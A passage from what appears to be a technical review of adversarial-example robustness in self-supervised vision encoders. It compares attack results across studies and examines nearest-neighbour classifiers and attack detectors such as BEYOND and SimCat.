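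SimCLR is slightly less robust than the supervised network until universal perturbations are added to the average, which makes it slightly more robust. Most of this advantage comes from one attack, SSP, which looks for a single pattern that distorts a network's inner features as much as possible. SSP reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 9.4% and SimCLR's only to 35.1%. Without SSP, both networks have an average relative drop in accuracy of about 54%.

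The supervised network did better against other universal attacks. One that targets the lowest layer left it with 26.7% accuracy and SimCLR with 7.8%. Çağatan and colleagues also count three versions of this attack separately. Including four versions each of two other families would have shifted the average again, and there is no rule for how many variants to include. An unweighted average is reasonable for an overview, but a lead of one or two points means very little.

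As it stands, nine of the 16 universal attacks are variants of just three methods, so those three methods largely determine the universal average.

### A version of PGD that did no better than one step

The studies' results conflict most clearly under PGD at 0.25/255. Both teams ran PGD for 40 steps, and Gupta and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracy of the four ResNet-50s that both teams tested.

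| ResNet-50, budget 0.25/255 | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | AutoAttack, Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.8% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 16.2% |
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.8% | 32.6% | 17.3% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 26.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| SwAV | 24.7% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 10.8% |

SimCLR's robust accuracy was 26.8% in one study and 10.9% in the other, though both used the same network, nominal budget and number of PGD steps. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is closer to the truth. The later study's PGD must have missed perturbations that the earlier study's PGD found.

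Its results look suspicious even without the comparison. SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL kept more accuracy after forty steps of PGD than after a single FGSM step. All eight ResNet-50s were also 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points more accurate after forty PGD steps than after twenty. These differences are tiny, but extra steps should uncover more errors. The attack was probably poorly tuned. Gradient masking can also let a one-step attack beat an iterative one, but it is unlikely here because the other team's PGD successfully followed the gradients of the same SimCLR network.

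A step size that is too large for the budget would produce this pattern. Suppose the attacker may change one input value by up to 0.25 brightness steps either way, and the loss is highest at a change of +0.1. With a step size of 0.5, PGD first moves to +0.5, and the projection pulls it back to +0.25. This is past the peak, so the gradient now points the other way and the next step lands on −0.25. PGD then keeps alternating between these two values and never gets close to the peak. With a step size of 0.05, it would reach the peak in two steps. Whenever the step is at least twice the budget, every value lands on one edge of the allowed range at every step, and PGD does little more than repeat FGSM from bad starting points.

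Neither study gives a step size in its description of these tests, so we can't check this directly, but the results at 1/255 fit the explanation. At that budget, the later study's PGD was stronger on all four shared networks. It left the supervised network with 0.28% accuracy and BYOL with 0.50%, compared with 0.65% and 1.89% in the earlier study, and going from 20 to 40 steps reduced accuracy, as it should. Using the same step size for both budgets could explain this. For example, a step of 0.5/255 is half the larger budget but twice the smaller one.

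This may not be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the extra steps did help slightly at 0.25/255. The settings may also contain separate errors. Çağatan and colleagues tested a smaller DINO transformer at 1/255, and it scored 0.00% after 20 steps of PGD and 3.84% after 40, which suggests the two runs differed in more than the number of steps.

Accuracy under the weaker version of PGD is about 15 or 16 points higher for SimCLR and SwAV, but only about 7 points higher for BYOL and the supervised network. SimCLR's relative drop in accuracy is 21 points larger than the supervised network's under the earlier study's PGD, but only 8 points larger under the later study's. Poor tuning of the attack therefore hid much of the fragility that Gupta and colleagues had reported.

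AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, so their PGD was not close to the worst case either. It also cut BYOL's lead in relative drop over the supervised network from 7 points to 2. The leads of MoCo v3, Barlow Twins and VICReg could shrink too, as neither team tested the ResNet-50 versions of these with AutoAttack. But a stronger attack does not always favour the supervised network. Among the transformers, the supervised network did slightly better than DINO under PGD at 0.25/255 (59.6% compared with 58.0%), but worse under AutoAttack (47.0% compared with 51.5%).

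Neither team had consistently stronger attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, PGD reduced the supervised ResNet-50 to 1.9% accuracy in the later study but only to 11.3% in the earlier one. Both teams still found the same order, with BYOL first, followed by the supervised network, SimCLR and SwAV.

### How the budget changes the ranking

Çağatan and colleagues' linear probes on CIFAR-10 show how much can depend on the budget. The table gives accuracy for four of their eight encoders.

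| Encoder, CIFAR-10 linear probe | FGSM, 0.25/255 | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD (40 steps), 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8% | 29.7% | 0.00% |
| SimCLR | 37.9% | 59.9% | 0.03% |
| MoCo v3 | 33.0% | 52.5% | 0.00% |
| SwAV | 19.4% | 47.5% | 0.00% |

Under FGSM, the supervised encoder was the best of the eight at the smaller budget and the worst at the larger one, which allowed changes four times as large. All seven self-supervised encoders became more accurate at the larger budget. Real robustness cannot increase with the budget, but measured accuracy can, because FGSM always takes the full step and can overshoot perturbations that would have worked.

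SimCLR scores 59.9% under FGSM at 1/255 but only 0.03% under PGD, so it isn't robust at that perturbation size. FGSM is probably a poor attack on SimCLR because SimCLR's loss curves more around the images than the supervised network's does. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on FGSM alone, including those in both studies' ImageNet tables, although overshooting should matter less at 0.25/255.

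The supervised encoder is also the most accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 0.25/255, at 36.5% after 40 steps, compared with 34.4% for MoCo v3 and 22.5% for SimCLR. The lead over MoCo v3 is small, and the attack may have been too weak at this budget. But on ImageNet, MoCo v3 was 7 points more accurate than the supervised network under the same attack. So the ranking can depend on the images even when the encoders, the attack and the team are the same.

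The result for DINO's transformer also depends on the attack budget. On ImageNet, it did about as well as the supervised transformer under FGSM and PGD at 0.25/255. Under PGD at 1/255, its accuracy fell to 14.1%, while the supervised transformer's fell only to 27.5%. A study that used only the smaller budget would have found the two about equally robust.

The debate about which ResNet features are sturdier has little practical importance. Under PGD at 1/255, which alters each colour value by at most one brightness step, no ResNet-50 in either ImageNet table exceeded 2% accuracy. The highest scores were 1.89% for BYOL in the earlier study and 1.50% for VICReg in the later one. The debate concerns even smaller changes, so it gives no good reason to choose a ResNet-50 for security.

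### What would settle the disagreement

The encoders are public, so someone could run AutoAttack at 0.25/255 on all eight ResNet-50s and the three transformers without any new training. This would remove the doubt about attack tuning, but it couldn't show why the encoders differ. Judging by BYOL, the advantage of the more robust self-supervised ResNets would probably shrink, and SimCLR and SwAV would probably remain behind the supervised network.

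Finding the cause would require training networks side by side, as Gupta and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet and with more methods. MoCo v3 should be among them, since it is the main counterexample to their explanation. Each method would need a ResNet and a transformer version, each compared with a supervised network of the same design that uses the same image alterations and training length. Each method would also need several training runs, because a single run doesn't show how much robustness varies by chance. Adding a few other supervised recipes would show whether the choice of baseline matters more than the presence of labels.

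The attack's step size should also shrink with the budget, and the attack should keep the most damaging perturbation it has found instead of the last one. Accuracy should not rise with more steps or a larger budget. Researchers could count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack at a given budget, as AutoAttack does, instead of averaging over attacks. They could then plot this accuracy over a range of budgets. The plot would show whether two networks' curves cross, in which case neither is more robust at every budget. Universal perturbations would need a separate plot.

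Finally, readers need step sizes and correct results for each attack to find errors. In Çağatan and colleagues' supplement, the fine-tuning tables for five datasets, including CIFAR-100 and pets, repeat the per-image results of the linear probe on aircraft. The printed averages don't match those rows. For Barlow Twins on CIFAR-100, for example, the rows average 16.3%, but the printed average is 35.9%. The averages may well be right and the rows copied by mistake, but nobody can confirm the fine-tuning results for these datasets from the published tables.

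## Classifying by nearest neighbours as a defence

Almost every robustness result so far comes from a classifier with a learned boundary, usually a linear probe. Such a boundary can pass close to an image even when its nearest neighbours all belong to the right class, so a small perturbation may move the image across the boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier changes its prediction only when the image's features move to where stored images of another class win the vote, which might take a larger perturbation. Instance discrimination seems well suited to this kind of classifier because it trains the similarities that the vote uses.

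### When a vote is hard to overturn

The idea holds exactly in a simple case. Suppose that only the single nearest stored image votes. Let a be the distance from the new image's features to the closest stored image of its own class, and b the distance to the closest one of any other class. Suppose also that the encoder never stretches distances, so that a change of ℓ2 length s in the pixels moves the features by at most s. An attacker can then raise a to at most a + s and lower b to at least b − s, so the label cannot change as long as

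s < (b − a)/2.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, trained such an encoder on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Using features from its first layer, they could guarantee the labels of 80% of test images against any change shorter than 0.5, and of 36% against any change shorter than 1. Using features from the deepest layer they tried, they could guarantee only 27% against changes shorter than 0.5, because the gap between a and b had shrunk by that layer.

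Ordinary encoders can stretch distances by a large factor, which shrinks the guarantee accordingly. Instance discrimination does nothing to prevent this for the changes an attacker would choose.

### Self-supervised features with a vote of 75

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*, tried the idea on photographs. They used an encoder called AMDIM, which learns by matching features, including those of small regions, across different altered versions of the same image. AMDIM is closely related to instance discrimination but is not the method of Wu and colleagues. They froze the trained encoder, ran the training images through it and stored the features from its second-to-last layer. To classify a new image, they found the 75 closest stored features and took the label from those.

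The attacker knows everything about the defence and picks a nearby group of 300 training images from another class, then changes the pixels of the image under attack to reduce the sum of squared distances between its features and theirs. The main version works like PGD. It takes ten steps with a small budget of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), and twenty steps with a large budget of 0.06 (about 15/255). Another version looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the predicted label.

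Chen and colleagues compared AMDIM with a supervised encoder of the same design on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. They attacked 1,000 test images that each classifier had labelled correctly, so the middle columns below show the share of those images that were still labelled correctly after the attack.

| Features with kNN vote | Clean accuracy | Survived, small budget | Survived, large budget | Average ℓ2 change needed |
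|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, supervised | 92.0% | 18.7% | 15.4% | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised | 84.6% | 51.9% | 27.7% | 0.667 |
| STL-10, supervised | 75.4% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 0.970 |
| STL-10, self-supervised | 86.1% | 54.9% | 44.7% | 1.591 |

The self-supervised features did much better, even after accounting for their lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When images misclassified before the attack are counted as errors, robust accuracy at the small budget was about 44% for the self-supervised features and 17% for the supervised ones. The STL-10 comparison is less even because the dataset has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and only the self-supervised encoder could learn from the unlabelled ones.

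The supervised results suggest that the attack was weak. Gupta and colleagues' supervised CIFAR-10 network, which had an ordinary classifier, scored 0.0% under PGD at 8/255. Here nearly a fifth of the images survived a similar budget, and doubling the budget removed only three more in every hundred. The vote may have helped, but the attack also had a poor target. For 300 images with average features c,

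Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖² = 300 · ‖f(x′) − c‖² + a constant,

so the attacker is really steering towards the centre of the group. That is further than necessary, since the label changes as soon as another class has the most votes among the 75 neighbours. An attack that aimed directly at this outcome should succeed with smaller changes.

Chen and colleagues also added a training step, in which they attack each training image at the small budget and train the finished encoder further with a contrastive loss. The positive pair is an image and its attacked version, and the negatives are attacked versions of other images. They say this needs no labels, although the attack as they define it requires knowing which images belong to another class.

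They applied the step to AMDIM and to Wu and colleagues' instance discrimination, which made both considerably more resistant to attack but slightly less accurate on clean images. Since the step is a form of adversarial training, we can learn little from this gain about the vote or about features from ordinary pretraining. On CIFAR-10, two supervised forms of adversarial training still did better. On STL-10, which has few labels, Chen and colleagues' method gave the better balance of clean accuracy and robustness.

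### Handwritten digits

Sitawarin and Wagner had already combined a vote among 75 nearest neighbours with features from several kinds of network on MNIST. Three of the networks learned without labels, though none by instance discrimination. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images, a variational autoencoder does the same with random noise added to the compressed code, and the third network learns to recognise an image's angle of rotation. The table shows the average ℓ2 change their attack needed to alter the predicted label, so higher is better.

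| Features with kNN vote, MNIST | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Supervised | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Supervised, trained for tight classes | 99.4% | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.8% | 2.09 |
| Rotation prediction | 91.3% | 2.22 |

The vote appeared to help the supervised network, which attacks could fool with an average change of only 1.47 when it used its own classifier. Two of the three unsupervised networks were about as robust as the supervised one, so training without labels did not help in general. The autoencoder was more robust, but its results were nearly the same as those for raw pixels, which suggests that its features resist attack mainly because they stay close to the input.

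Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how much each network can magnify a tiny change in the pixels. The factor was about 1.5 for the autoencoder, 26 for the supervised network and 38 for the network trained to form tight classes. That last network was the most accurate but also the easiest to attack, so its well-separated classes did not make up for its sensitive encoder.

None of this carried over well to photographs. On CIFAR-10, most of the unsupervised features gave such poor accuracy with a nearest-neighbour vote that Sitawarin and Wagner did not pursue them. An ordinary supervised ResNet became less robust when a vote replaced its classifier, with the average change needed to fool it falling from 0.21 to 0.14. A vote seemed to help an adversarially trained ResNet, raising the figure from 1.24 to 2.30, but this improvement is reliable only if the attack found nearly the smallest change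 that would work.

### How an attacker gets a gradient from a vote

Counting the neighbours' votes leaves no usable gradient, which is one of the forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute for the count.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes a smooth version of a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour. The smooth version averages the labels of all training images instead of copying the label of the closest one. Each training image z has a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²), where x is the image being classified. This version has a gradient that FGSM can use.

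The weighted vote of Wu and colleagues has the same form. For vectors of length 1, ‖z − x‖² equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity, so the weight is proportional to exp(s/0.5). This is their formula with a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.07. Their classifier is therefore already smooth, apart from the cutoff at 200 neighbours, and an attacker could take its gradient directly, updating the list of neighbours as the attack changes the image.

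Later attacks mostly targeted deep kNN, a defence that Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018. It takes a vote among nearest neighbours at several layers of a network and adds up the results. Their own attack on it, which pulls an image's first-layer features towards those of one image from another class, had little success.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a better attack in three steps:

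1. Find the wrong class whose average image is closest to the image under attack.
2. Choose the training images of that class that are closest to it, as guides.
3. Use gradient descent to find a permitted change δ that minimizes Σᵢ σ(‖f(xᵢ) − f(x + δ)‖ − η), summed over the guides xᵢ and over the layers.

Here η is the typical distance from an image to its 75th neighbour, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A guide well within distance η already has a vote, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The same is true of a guide far beyond η. The attack therefore concentrates on guides near the threshold, where a small movement can gain a vote.

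On MNIST, deep kNN classified 98.83% of clean images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, accuracy was 88.91% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack and 17.44% under the new one. A change of 0.2 (51/255) is large, but the digits are nearly black and white, and people can usually still read them. An ℓ2 attack reduced accuracy to zero.

*AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) approximates the vote with a small network, trained on the encoder's features to predict the share of neighbours in each class. It then runs ordinary gradient attacks through the small network. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this reduced deep kNN's accuracy from 90.35% to 10.23%. An iterative attack on the underlying network, which ignored the vote, still reduced it to 17.90%. Once an attack has moved the features far enough to fool the underlying network's own classifier, the neighbours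 usually change as well.

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) then improved their attack and tested it on three defences, including their own, using 100 MNIST test images per model. The old version chose its guides and threshold only once, although both become outdated as the attack changes the image. The new one recomputes them regularly, also pushes the image away from those of the right class, and starts from several different points.

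| Model, MNIST | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ2 change, 2019 attack | Average ℓ2 change, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on raw pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| kNN on one layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| kNN on pooled layers | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| kNN on one layer, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

For comparison, a standard attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool the same network with its ordinary classifier, and 2.83 after adversarial training. The vote thus gave modest protection in two of the three designs and none in the third. On the adversarially trained network it apparently reduced robustness, since 2.30 is well below 2.83, though clean accuracy was higher with the vote (98.7% against 96.5%).

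These results cast doubt on the earlier favourable ones. The 2019 figures for the autoencoder and for adversarially trained features came from a version of the older attack. Sitawarin and Wagner did not retest the autoencoder, but they found that raw pixels lost a third of their apparent robustness, and the autoencoder's features had behaved much like raw pixels.

### ASK as an attack and as a reply

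Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, made the smooth version of the vote closer to the real one by including every class. For each class c, they take the K training images closest to the attacked image and compute

S(c) = exp(average similarity to those K images / τ).

The loss is −log [ S(right class) / Σ S(c) ], with the sum over all classes. It resembles InfoNCE, but with groups of neighbours in place of single images. The attacker uses PGD steps to raise this loss, which moves the image away from its own class and towards other nearby classes.

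The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 network adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. Deep kNN classified each image by a vote among five neighbours, and the attacks used perturbations of up to 8/255. The last column shows accuracy after a new form of adversarial training.

| Layers that vote | AdvKnn attack | Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack | ASK attack | ASK attack, after ASK training |
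|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block | 58.9% | 60.7% | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Fourth block | 50.5% | 50.8% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Both | 54.1% | 54.9% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

Under the older attacks, the defence seemed to classify more than half of the images correctly. ASK lowered that accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. It also worked when the attacker had to guess which layers vote. When only the fourth block voted and the attack targeted both blocks, accuracy was 37.1%, practically the same as when the attacker knew which block voted.

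ASK training, the corresponding defence, trains the network on the usual attacked images and on images that raise the ASK loss, so that both losses stay low. It gained 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 4 on a set of ten ImageNet classes. It also raised the accuracy of the network's ordinary classifier under PGD at 8/255 from 31.7% to 40.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the vote only against the attack used in training and the two weaker ones, so a new attack might lower these figures. Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training of the encoder.

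Of the images that survived the attack, 87% had started with all of their 50 nearest neighbours in the right class, compared with 23% of the images whose classification the attack changed. As originally hoped, an image surrounded by others of its own class is harder to move. But instance discrimination pushes images of the same class apart, so it may produce fewer such images than supervised training does.

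AdvKnn, the 2020 attack and ASK all targeted networks trained with labels. None of them tested Chen and colleagues' self-supervised defence, although three people worked on both that defence and AdvKnn, and no later test has come to light. The defence's advantage over supervised features could well survive such a test. On MNIST, the 2020 attack needed changes 8% to 37% smaller than the 2019 attack did, depending on the model, whereas Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.667 would have to fall by 43% to match the supervised 0.378. The survival rates, such as 51.9%, are much less trustworthy because the attack did not model the vote.

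### How far the features have to move

In Wu and colleagues' vote, each neighbour has a weight of exp(s/0.07), where s is its similarity to the image being classified, so a rise of 0.1 in similarity multiplies its vote by exp(0.1/0.07) ≈ 4.2. Suppose that an image of a cat has 200 neighbours, 150 cats and 50 dogs, all with a similarity of 0.8. The cats win by three to one. If an attacker raises the image's similarity to the dogs to 0.9 and leaves its similarity to the cats at 0.8, the 50 dogs count as much as 50 × 4.2 = 210 neighbours at 0.8, and the dogs win by 210 to 150.

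A smaller shift would be enough. The dogs tie with the cats in the vote once their similarity to the image exceeds the cats' by 0.07 × ln 3 ≈ 0.077. If all the cats share one point on the sphere, all the dogs share another, and the similarity between the two points is 0.6, the attacker only has to turn the image's feature vector by about 5°.

A large majority of neighbours therefore gives little protection in this weighted vote. A single neighbour can outvote 199 equally close neighbours from another class if its similarity is more than 0.07 × ln 199 ≈ 0.37 higher than theirs. An unweighted vote counts each neighbour equally, but when many stored images are almost equally close, a small rotation of the features can still replace a large part of the neighbour list. In both cases, robustness depends mostly on how far a permitted change in the pixels can move the features.

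Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* that a tiny perturbation can give an image unrelated nearest neighbours. They trained an encoder with BYOL and used it to search CIFAR-10 for the images with the highest cosine similarity to a picture of an airplane from the same dataset. The closest matches resembled the airplane in appearance or subject. They then perturbed the airplane so slightly that it looked the same, and searched again. This time the closest matches were animals, which resembled the airplane in neither appearance nor subject.

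This demonstration has no classifier, so the failure must come from the encoder. A vote among the new neighbours would have labelled the airplane as an animal. BYOL uses no negative pairs, so false negatives can't be the reason. A single example doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds, but Gowal and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on BYOL features. It was 94.76% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under a combination of strong attacks with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5.

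They then trained the linear classifier on attacked images while leaving the encoder unchanged, which raised robust accuracy only to 0.05%. A neighbour vote is a different kind of classifier, and they did not measure its accuracy under attack. But it would use the same features, and the search results suggest that an attacker can move those features almost anywhere.

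## Detecting attacks from an image's neighbours

A nearest-neighbour vote fails when an attacker moves the features it relies on, but features can also be used to detect attacks. The original classifier labels images as before, while a second network checks each image and rejects those that seem to have been attacked. An attack aimed only at the classifier may leave traces in the second network's features, so even a fragile encoder could help detect it.

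He, Yang and colleagues introduced BEYOND, a detector of this kind, in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) and published an extended version under the same title in 2024.

### Altered copies as neighbours

BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of the incoming image and treats those as its neighbours, so it stores no images, unlike a nearest-neighbour vote. The alterations are crops, mirror flips, colour changes and conversion to grey, the same kinds that the encoder learned to ignore in training. A fixed random seed gives each image the same copies every time, so the detector does not benefit from randomness.

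The encoder is SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL. On top of the frozen encoder sit a linear classifier, trained with labels, and a projection head. BEYOND checks an image in four steps:

1. The original classifier labels the image.
2. The self-supervised encoder and its linear classifier label the 50 copies. BEYOND counts how many of these labels match the original classifier's label.
3. The encoder and projection head compute features for the image and its copies. BEYOND counts how many copies have a cosine similarity to the image above a set value.
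4. If either count is too low, BEYOND rejects the image.

(The published pseudocode counts the dissimilar copies in step 3, which would reject the wrong images, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". If the second network still labels 45 of the 50 copies "cat", at most five are labelled "dog", and BEYOND rejects the image.

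He, Yang and colleagues set the thresholds so that BEYOND wrongly rejects 5% of clean images. This requires clean images but no examples of attacks.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The table shows the share of attacked images that BEYOND detected at this 5% false-alarm rate, when the attacks targeted only the classifier and had a budget of 8/255. (CW looks for as small a change as possible.)

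| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| CW | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

An attack that is better at fooling the classifier is not necessarily harder to detect. AutoAttack is the strongest of these attacks against a classifier, but BEYOND detected it more often than it detected FGSM on all three datasets.

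A false-alarm rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images were attacked with PGD, BEYOND, performing as it does on CIFAR-10, would catch about 83 of them but also reject about 5,000 clean images, or about 60 for every attack it catches. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 3% reduces the share of PGD attacks it detects from 82.8% to 69.5%.

On ImageNet, disagreements between the two networks about clean images also limit the label test. The original classifier is right on 80.9% of clean images and the self-supervised one on 68.3%, so they must disagree on at least one in eight. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test has to accept many images on which the networks disagree, which probably makes some attacks harder to catch.

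BEYOND also works with other encoders. He, Yang and colleagues compared them by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC was highest with MoCo v3, a form of instance discrimination, at 98.3%. It was 96.5% with SimSiam, 94.8% with SwAV and 89.3% with DeepCluster v2, which learns by grouping images. The researchers suggest that SwAV and DeepCluster v2 do worse because they compare images with the centres of groups, whereas the detector compares versions of an image directly.

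### Why fragile features can reveal an attack

An attacker can easily move self-supervised features by computing the perturbation from the encoder itself. A perturbation computed from another network may not have the same effect. Li, Wang and colleagues found this when they tried perturbations made for supervised networks on self-supervised ones. If the perturbation doesn't transfer, the second network still recognises the cat, and the label test detects the attack.

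Architecture can matter too. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports that attacks computed on one detector mostly carried over to others in the same architecture family. Detecting AI-generated images is a different task, but the result suggests choosing a second network that differs from the classifier in architecture as well as training. Both networks in BEYOND's main CIFAR experiments were ResNet-18s, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the good detection rates there.

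Even if the perturbation does move the second network's features, it may have less effect on the altered copies. He, Yang and colleagues make this argument with a linear approximation. Let δ be the perturbation, W an alteration such as a crop, and f the encoder. The attack moves the features of the image by about ∇f(x)δ and those of the copy by about ∇f(x)Wδ. A clean image and its copy have nearly the same features, so after the attack they are at least

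‖∇f(x)δ‖ − ‖∇f(x)Wδ‖

apart, ignoring small terms. If the image moves by 10 units and the copy by only 3, they end up at least 7 apart, and the similarity test can catch the attack. In this case the encoder's fragility helps the detector, because a large movement is easier to notice.

The argument assumes that altering an image weakens the perturbation, but some alterations do this much better than others. He, Yang and colleagues derived a condition for an alteration to be effective and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. Rotation met the condition for 99.9% of images and colour changes for 99.0%, but mirror flips for only 25.9%. A detector that used rotation, resizing and colour changes had an average AUC of 97.1% over four attacks, compared with 92.6% for one that used crops, flips and conversion to grey.

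Both tests fail if the perturbation moves the image and its copies together to the features of the wrong class, because the copies then have the wrong label and are still similar to the image. This is unlikely when the attack targets only a separate classifier, but an attacker who knows about the detector will aim for it. The label test would also be less useful if the original classifier were a linear probe on the same encoder, since any attack on the classifier would then also attack the features the detector uses.

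### Learning to recognise attacks from a few examples

Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, used a simpler detector, SimCat, which does not use neighbours. They ran clean and attacked images through a frozen SimCLR encoder and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier has only 2,049 adjustable numbers, one for each of the 2,048 features plus a constant, so it can learn from very few examples. Unlike BEYOND, it needs some attacked images for training.

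SimCLR was chosen because distances between its features match human perception fairly well. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average feature distance between clean and attacked images correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

The table shows SimCat's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows SimCat's lead over a linear detector on the features of a supervised ResNet-50.

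| Dataset and attacks | Attacked examples for training | Accuracy | Lead over supervised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD at 8/255 | 2 | 77.3% | 15.0 points |
| SVHN, PGD at 8/255 | 5 | 82.5% | 13.9 points |
| SVHN, PGD at 8/255 | 50 | 94.2% | 8.4 points |
| ImageNet, eight attacks | 5 of each | 68.5% | 6.4 points |
| ImageNet, eight attacks | 100 of each | 79.2% | 4.4 points |

With 100 examples of each attack on ImageNet, a similar linear classifier identified the right attack from eight options 58.1% of the time, 15.3 percentage points more than with supervised features. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

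These results suggest that attacks leave a clearer trace in SimCLR's features than in supervised ones. They do not show that SimCLR's features resist attack. The detector can work only if attacks change the features in a recognisable way, so it can work well even when the features are highly fragile.

Recognising a new kind of attack is harder. When Moayeri and Feizi trained SimCat on seven of the eight attacks, with 20 examples of each, and tested it on the eighth, its accuracy averaged 71.1%. Its accuracy on CW was only 51.1%, about the same as guessing. BEYOND detected CW fairly well without being trained on any attacks, although the two studies used different settings.

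### Stored images, in training and in use

Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, used instance discrimination more directly for detection. They trained an encoder without labels on 50,000 ImageNet images, using three losses. The first matches altered versions of the same image, as in SimCLR, and the second groups similar images around prototypes. The third trains the encoder to tell apart images that share a prototype, which is meant to preserve details that grouping would blur. It uses what they call a discrimination bank, which stores up to ten feature vectors for each prototype.

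The discrimination bank resembles the memory bank of Wu and colleagues, but Li, Angelov and Suri discard it after training, so the finished detector doesn't look up stored neighbours.

Li, Angelov and Suri tested their detector with seven standard attacks on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The largest version correctly identified 86.8% of attacked images and 93.8% of clean ones, a false alarm rate of about 6%. SimCat scored 72.9% and 85.1%, and a detector based on DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder, scored 82.8% and 92.5%. The smallest version has 26.8 million parameters and did about as well as DINOv2, which has a billion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discrimination bank, because they also replaced the encoder's convolutions with attention layers and used two other losses. None of the seven attacks was designed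 to evade their detector.

In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) detect attacks by comparing each new image with a stored collection of clean images and attacked versions of them. The features they compare come from the last hidden layer of the supervised classifier they are defending, not from a self-supervised encoder. For each new image, the detector finds the five nearest stored images and then the nearest neighbours of those. It links the images into a graph using a distance rule learned in training, and a second network predicts from the graph whether the new image has been attacked.

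The table compares AUCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks not designed to evade the detector. Here, Deep kNN detects attacks by flagging images whose neighbours come from a mix of classes.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | 61.6% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Neighbourhood graph, trained on CW only | 98.5% | 63.1% | 58.5% |
| Neighbourhood graph, trained on the attack it faces | 99.9% | 91.4% | 84.0% |
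| BEYOND | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The graph detector depends heavily on being trained on the attack it has to detect, at least for PGD and AutoAttack. BEYOND avoids this problem because it compares an image with its own copies and needs no collection of attacked images. On ImageNet, the graph detector did slightly better than BEYOND against FGSM and PGD when trained on those attacks, with AUCs of 99.5% and 98.4%, compared with 97.6% and 96.3% for BEYOND.

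### Attacking the classifier and detector together

All the results so far are for an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both networks.

Abusnaina and colleagues tried a limited version of this. They changed CW so that it also moves the image's features away from the stored attacked images, and their detector still had an AUC of 84.4% on CIFAR-10. They call this a white-box attack, but their attacker doesn't know the parameters of the network that classifies the graph. An attacker who knew them could follow that network's gradient directly, so the result probably overstates the detector's robustness.

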